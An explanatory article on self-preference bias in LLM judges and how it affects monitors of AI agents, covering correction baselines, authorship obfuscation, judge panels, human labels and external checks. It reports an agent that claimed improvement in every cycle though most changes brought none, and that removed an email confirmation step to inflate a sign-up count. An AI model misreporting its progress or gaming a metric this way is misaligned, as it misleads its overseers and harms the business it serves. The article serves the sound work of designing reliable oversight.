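### Why can a judge that fails a task look biased?

Suppose a judge model answers a math problem with 12, another model answers 15, and 15 is correct. The judge couldn't solve the problem, so it can't tell which answer is right and picks at random. Over many such problems, it chooses its own wrong answer half the time. Researchers who look only at the problems it got wrong will report a harmful self-preference of 50%, although the judge would have been just as likely to choose another model's wrong answer.

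Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, correct for this with what they call the Evaluator Quality Baseline. They replace the judge's wrong answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question, say 14, and have the judge compare it with the same correct answer:

Excess self-preference = chance of choosing its own wrong answer − chance of choosing another model's wrong answer

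A judge that guesses has an excess of 50% − 50% = 0. A judge that chose its own wrong answer 70% of the time and the other model's wrong answer 50% of the time would have an excess of 20 percentage points.

They reran the tests from four earlier studies with this correction, using 37,448 evaluation pairs. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On average, the judges' uncertainty explained 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method had measured.

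The smallest models illustrate the problem. In *Beyond the Surface*, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had a DBG score of 41.7%, which suggests extreme favoritism. But the model was almost certainly guessing. When Roytburg and colleagues tested it on the same kind of open-ended question, it chose its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time, 0.2 points below the baseline.

The correction didn't always remove the bias. On exam questions, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time, and 19.3 points of that remained afterward. On news summaries, by contrast, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than other models' inferior ones.

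The 51% figure partly depends on how many examples each test had. Qwen2.5-7B's excess of 9.4 points on math problems narrowly missed significance because the model had given only 29 wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B's excess of just 3.1 points on translations was significant because there were 690 examples. A result that lost its significance may therefore still reflect a real bias.

Another weakness is that two wrong answers can contain different mistakes, and one may be more convincing. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements that made the same mistake as the judge, and reported similar results with more uncertainty.

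A developer could adapt this method to action monitors by collecting tasks on which both the monitor's model and another model wrote a vulnerable patch. If the monitor approves 40% of its own model's vulnerable patches and 38% of the other model's, its errors come mainly from missing vulnerabilities, so hiding the author would accomplish little. The correction identifies the cause of the errors but doesn't reduce them, and the monitor still approves 40% of its own model's vulnerable patches.

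### Does it help to remove identifying text?

If a judge favors answers it recognizes as its own, disguising them should make it fairer. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested this with questions about long stories and articles. Each of five models compared its own answer and explanation with those of another model. The study focused on cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

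One evaluation design replaced two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms chosen by a separate model, so that none of the judges influenced the choice. After this change, the judges recognized their own work less often and chose the correct answer more often.

To test whether the synonyms had made the explanations worse, the researchers showed the same altered explanations to judges that had written neither answer. These judges' preferences changed much less. In a check on 500 examples, human raters also considered the original and altered versions equally good.

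Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They expected the bias to shrink again, but it grew. With the difference in style gone, the judge still chose the answer it agreed with. They call this shared belief, and they argue that nobody can remove it completely, because a judge has to use its beliefs about what is correct.

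Style still affected the stronger models' judgments, though. The three larger models were more likely to accept the other model's correct choice when it came with an explanation that the judge had written for it.

Rewriting both answers in a neutral style may work better than rewriting both in the judge's style. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" style. Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score fell from 18.7% to 7.2%, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 3.3% to 1.4%.

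When evaluating an agent's actions, a developer can safely remove the model's name, its comments and its account of what it was doing. Rewording the action itself is riskier than swapping synonyms in an essay, because a small change to a command can make it delete a different folder. A paraphrase can also hide the danger by turning "deleted the folder without checking for a backup" into "cleaned up the folder". Mahbub and Feng restyled code only in ways that left its results unchanged on the available tests, and this also reduced self-recognition and harmful self-preference.

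Removing identifying text therefore weakens recognition, but it leaves shared errors in place.

### Are several judges better than one?

A majority vote among unrelated judges, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini models, limits the effect of any slight favoritism each has toward its own family. The DBG score calculation relies on the same idea, since it assumes that the judges' biases are small or roughly cancel out.

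Errors that judges share don't cancel out in a majority vote. Suppose three judges each miss 10 of 100 dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, a majority vote misses only about three. If all three judges have five misses in common and the rest are independent, the vote misses about six, and adding judges that miss the same five can't bring the total below five.

Models from different companies can acquire the same blind spots because they learn from similar text. *Play Favorites* (2025) lists biases found in language models used as judges, including preferences for longer answers, answers in a certain position and text that is easy to predict. The human audit of red-teaming judges described earlier also found types of request on which the judges agreed with each other but not with people.

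Switching to a single different model has the same limitation. If the agent and the new monitor both learned the outdated fact that a cloud service keeps deleted files for 30 days, the monitor will approve the agent's deletion even without any favoritism. The monitor also has to be good at the task. In the study by Chen, Wei and colleagues, models that solved more problems were better at judging answers, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. In Cuadron and Gupta's blind code reviews, even judges from other companies did little better than guessing.

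People can catch some errors that models share, but human annotation is expensive. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two models score their 2,000 answers, and estimate that human annotation would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. They also had three experts sort 1,000 of the answers, chosen to be difficult, into groups of equal quality. The models' scores and the experts' groups agreed 79.8% of the time on whether two answers were equally good.

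A sensible compromise is to have people label a sample of actions and use their labels to check the panel. The sample should include actions that every judge approved, since the judges may all have made the same error. The people shouldn't see which model took the action or how the monitor rated it, since either could influence them. They also need enough time and context to judge each action.

### What can checks outside the model add?

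Software can answer some questions without relying on anyone's opinion. It can run a test suite, compare a database before and after an action, or check whether an email went to an outside address. The results don't depend on who wrote the code or sent the email.

A small experiment from July 2026 suggests how much such evidence can matter. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly edit a website to increase sign-ups. A simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of artificial users would sign up, based on features such as text length and the number of steps. The simulator ran on a separate network that the agent couldn't reach.

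In each cycle, the agent proposed a change, and one of three evaluators decided whether to keep it. One accepted the agent's claim of improvement. Another was a stronger model that read the files, the proposed change and its own earlier decisions, and was told to reject the change unless there was good evidence for it. The third used the simulator's sign-up count. Each evaluator had three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles across all three evaluators. The website started with about 33 sign-ups.

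| Who decided | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Best sign-up count | Final sign-up count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A separate, stronger model | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, although 56% of its changes brought none. The separate model was more critical, but it still accepted many harmful changes and rejected 38% of the real improvements. In one case, it approved a more attractive page header, and sign-ups fell by 23. The simulator's 0% follows from the rule, which was to accept a change only if the simulated count rose.

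Park and Choi also ran a second task, in which the agent had to meet five written requirements, such as including an email field and keeping the text between 40 and 80 words. The separate model could check these in the files, and it no longer accepted any useless changes. Accepting the agent's own claims still failed half the time. A separate judge can work very well if it can see the evidence it needs. In the sign-up task, the judge could see the page header but not how the simulated users would respond to it.

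This is a pilot study with one agent model and few runs, and it doesn't measure self-attribution bias. The agent never rated its work on a scale, and the first evaluator took the agent's word. The 44% also depends on the simulator. The judge applied common marketing advice, while the simulator followed a formula that the judge didn't know. Real users might have liked the new page header.

An outside check can also measure the wrong thing. When the agent removed the email confirmation step for new users, the simulator counted more sign-ups and accepted the change. The separate model had rejected a change of this kind because it would let in unverified accounts, and a business might well agree with the model. It may be best to use the count as evidence and still have a judge look for ways the agent raised it at the expense of something else.

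Another limitation is that checking a database reveals a harmful deletion only after it has happened. To get outside evidence before approving an action, a developer can run the command on a copy or have the system list what it would delete. This works for files and code, but a developer can't use a copy to test the effect of leaking a document to someone. The agent must also be unable to control the checks.

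### How do the designs compare?

The table lists which influences each design removes, which remain, and what its drawbacks are. The cross-model comparison, the DBG score and the Evaluator Quality Baseline remove influences from an estimate of bias but do not change the monitor's verdicts.

| Design | What it removes | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation with the same facts | Format | Recognition, shared errors | A separate model call |
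| Cross-model comparison | Differences between the actions, general effects of format | Favoritism and shared errors that affect both formats equally | Four sets of ratings |
| DBG score | Quality, as far as the gold judgments are right | Guessing, errors shared with the gold judges | A panel or known answers |
| Evaluator Quality Baseline | Quality, guessing on hard tasks | Differences between the wrong answers | Matching failures from other models |
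| Removing identifying text | Part of recognition | Shared errors | Editing, with a risk of changing the facts |
| Panel of unrelated judges | Much of any one judge's favoritism | Errors common to the panel | Several model calls |
| Human labels | Many errors that models share | Human mistakes and inattention | Roughly $2.50 to $3.75 per answer in one estimate |
| Tests and system state | Format, recognition and shared beliefs | Whatever the check doesn't measure | Building and protecting the check |
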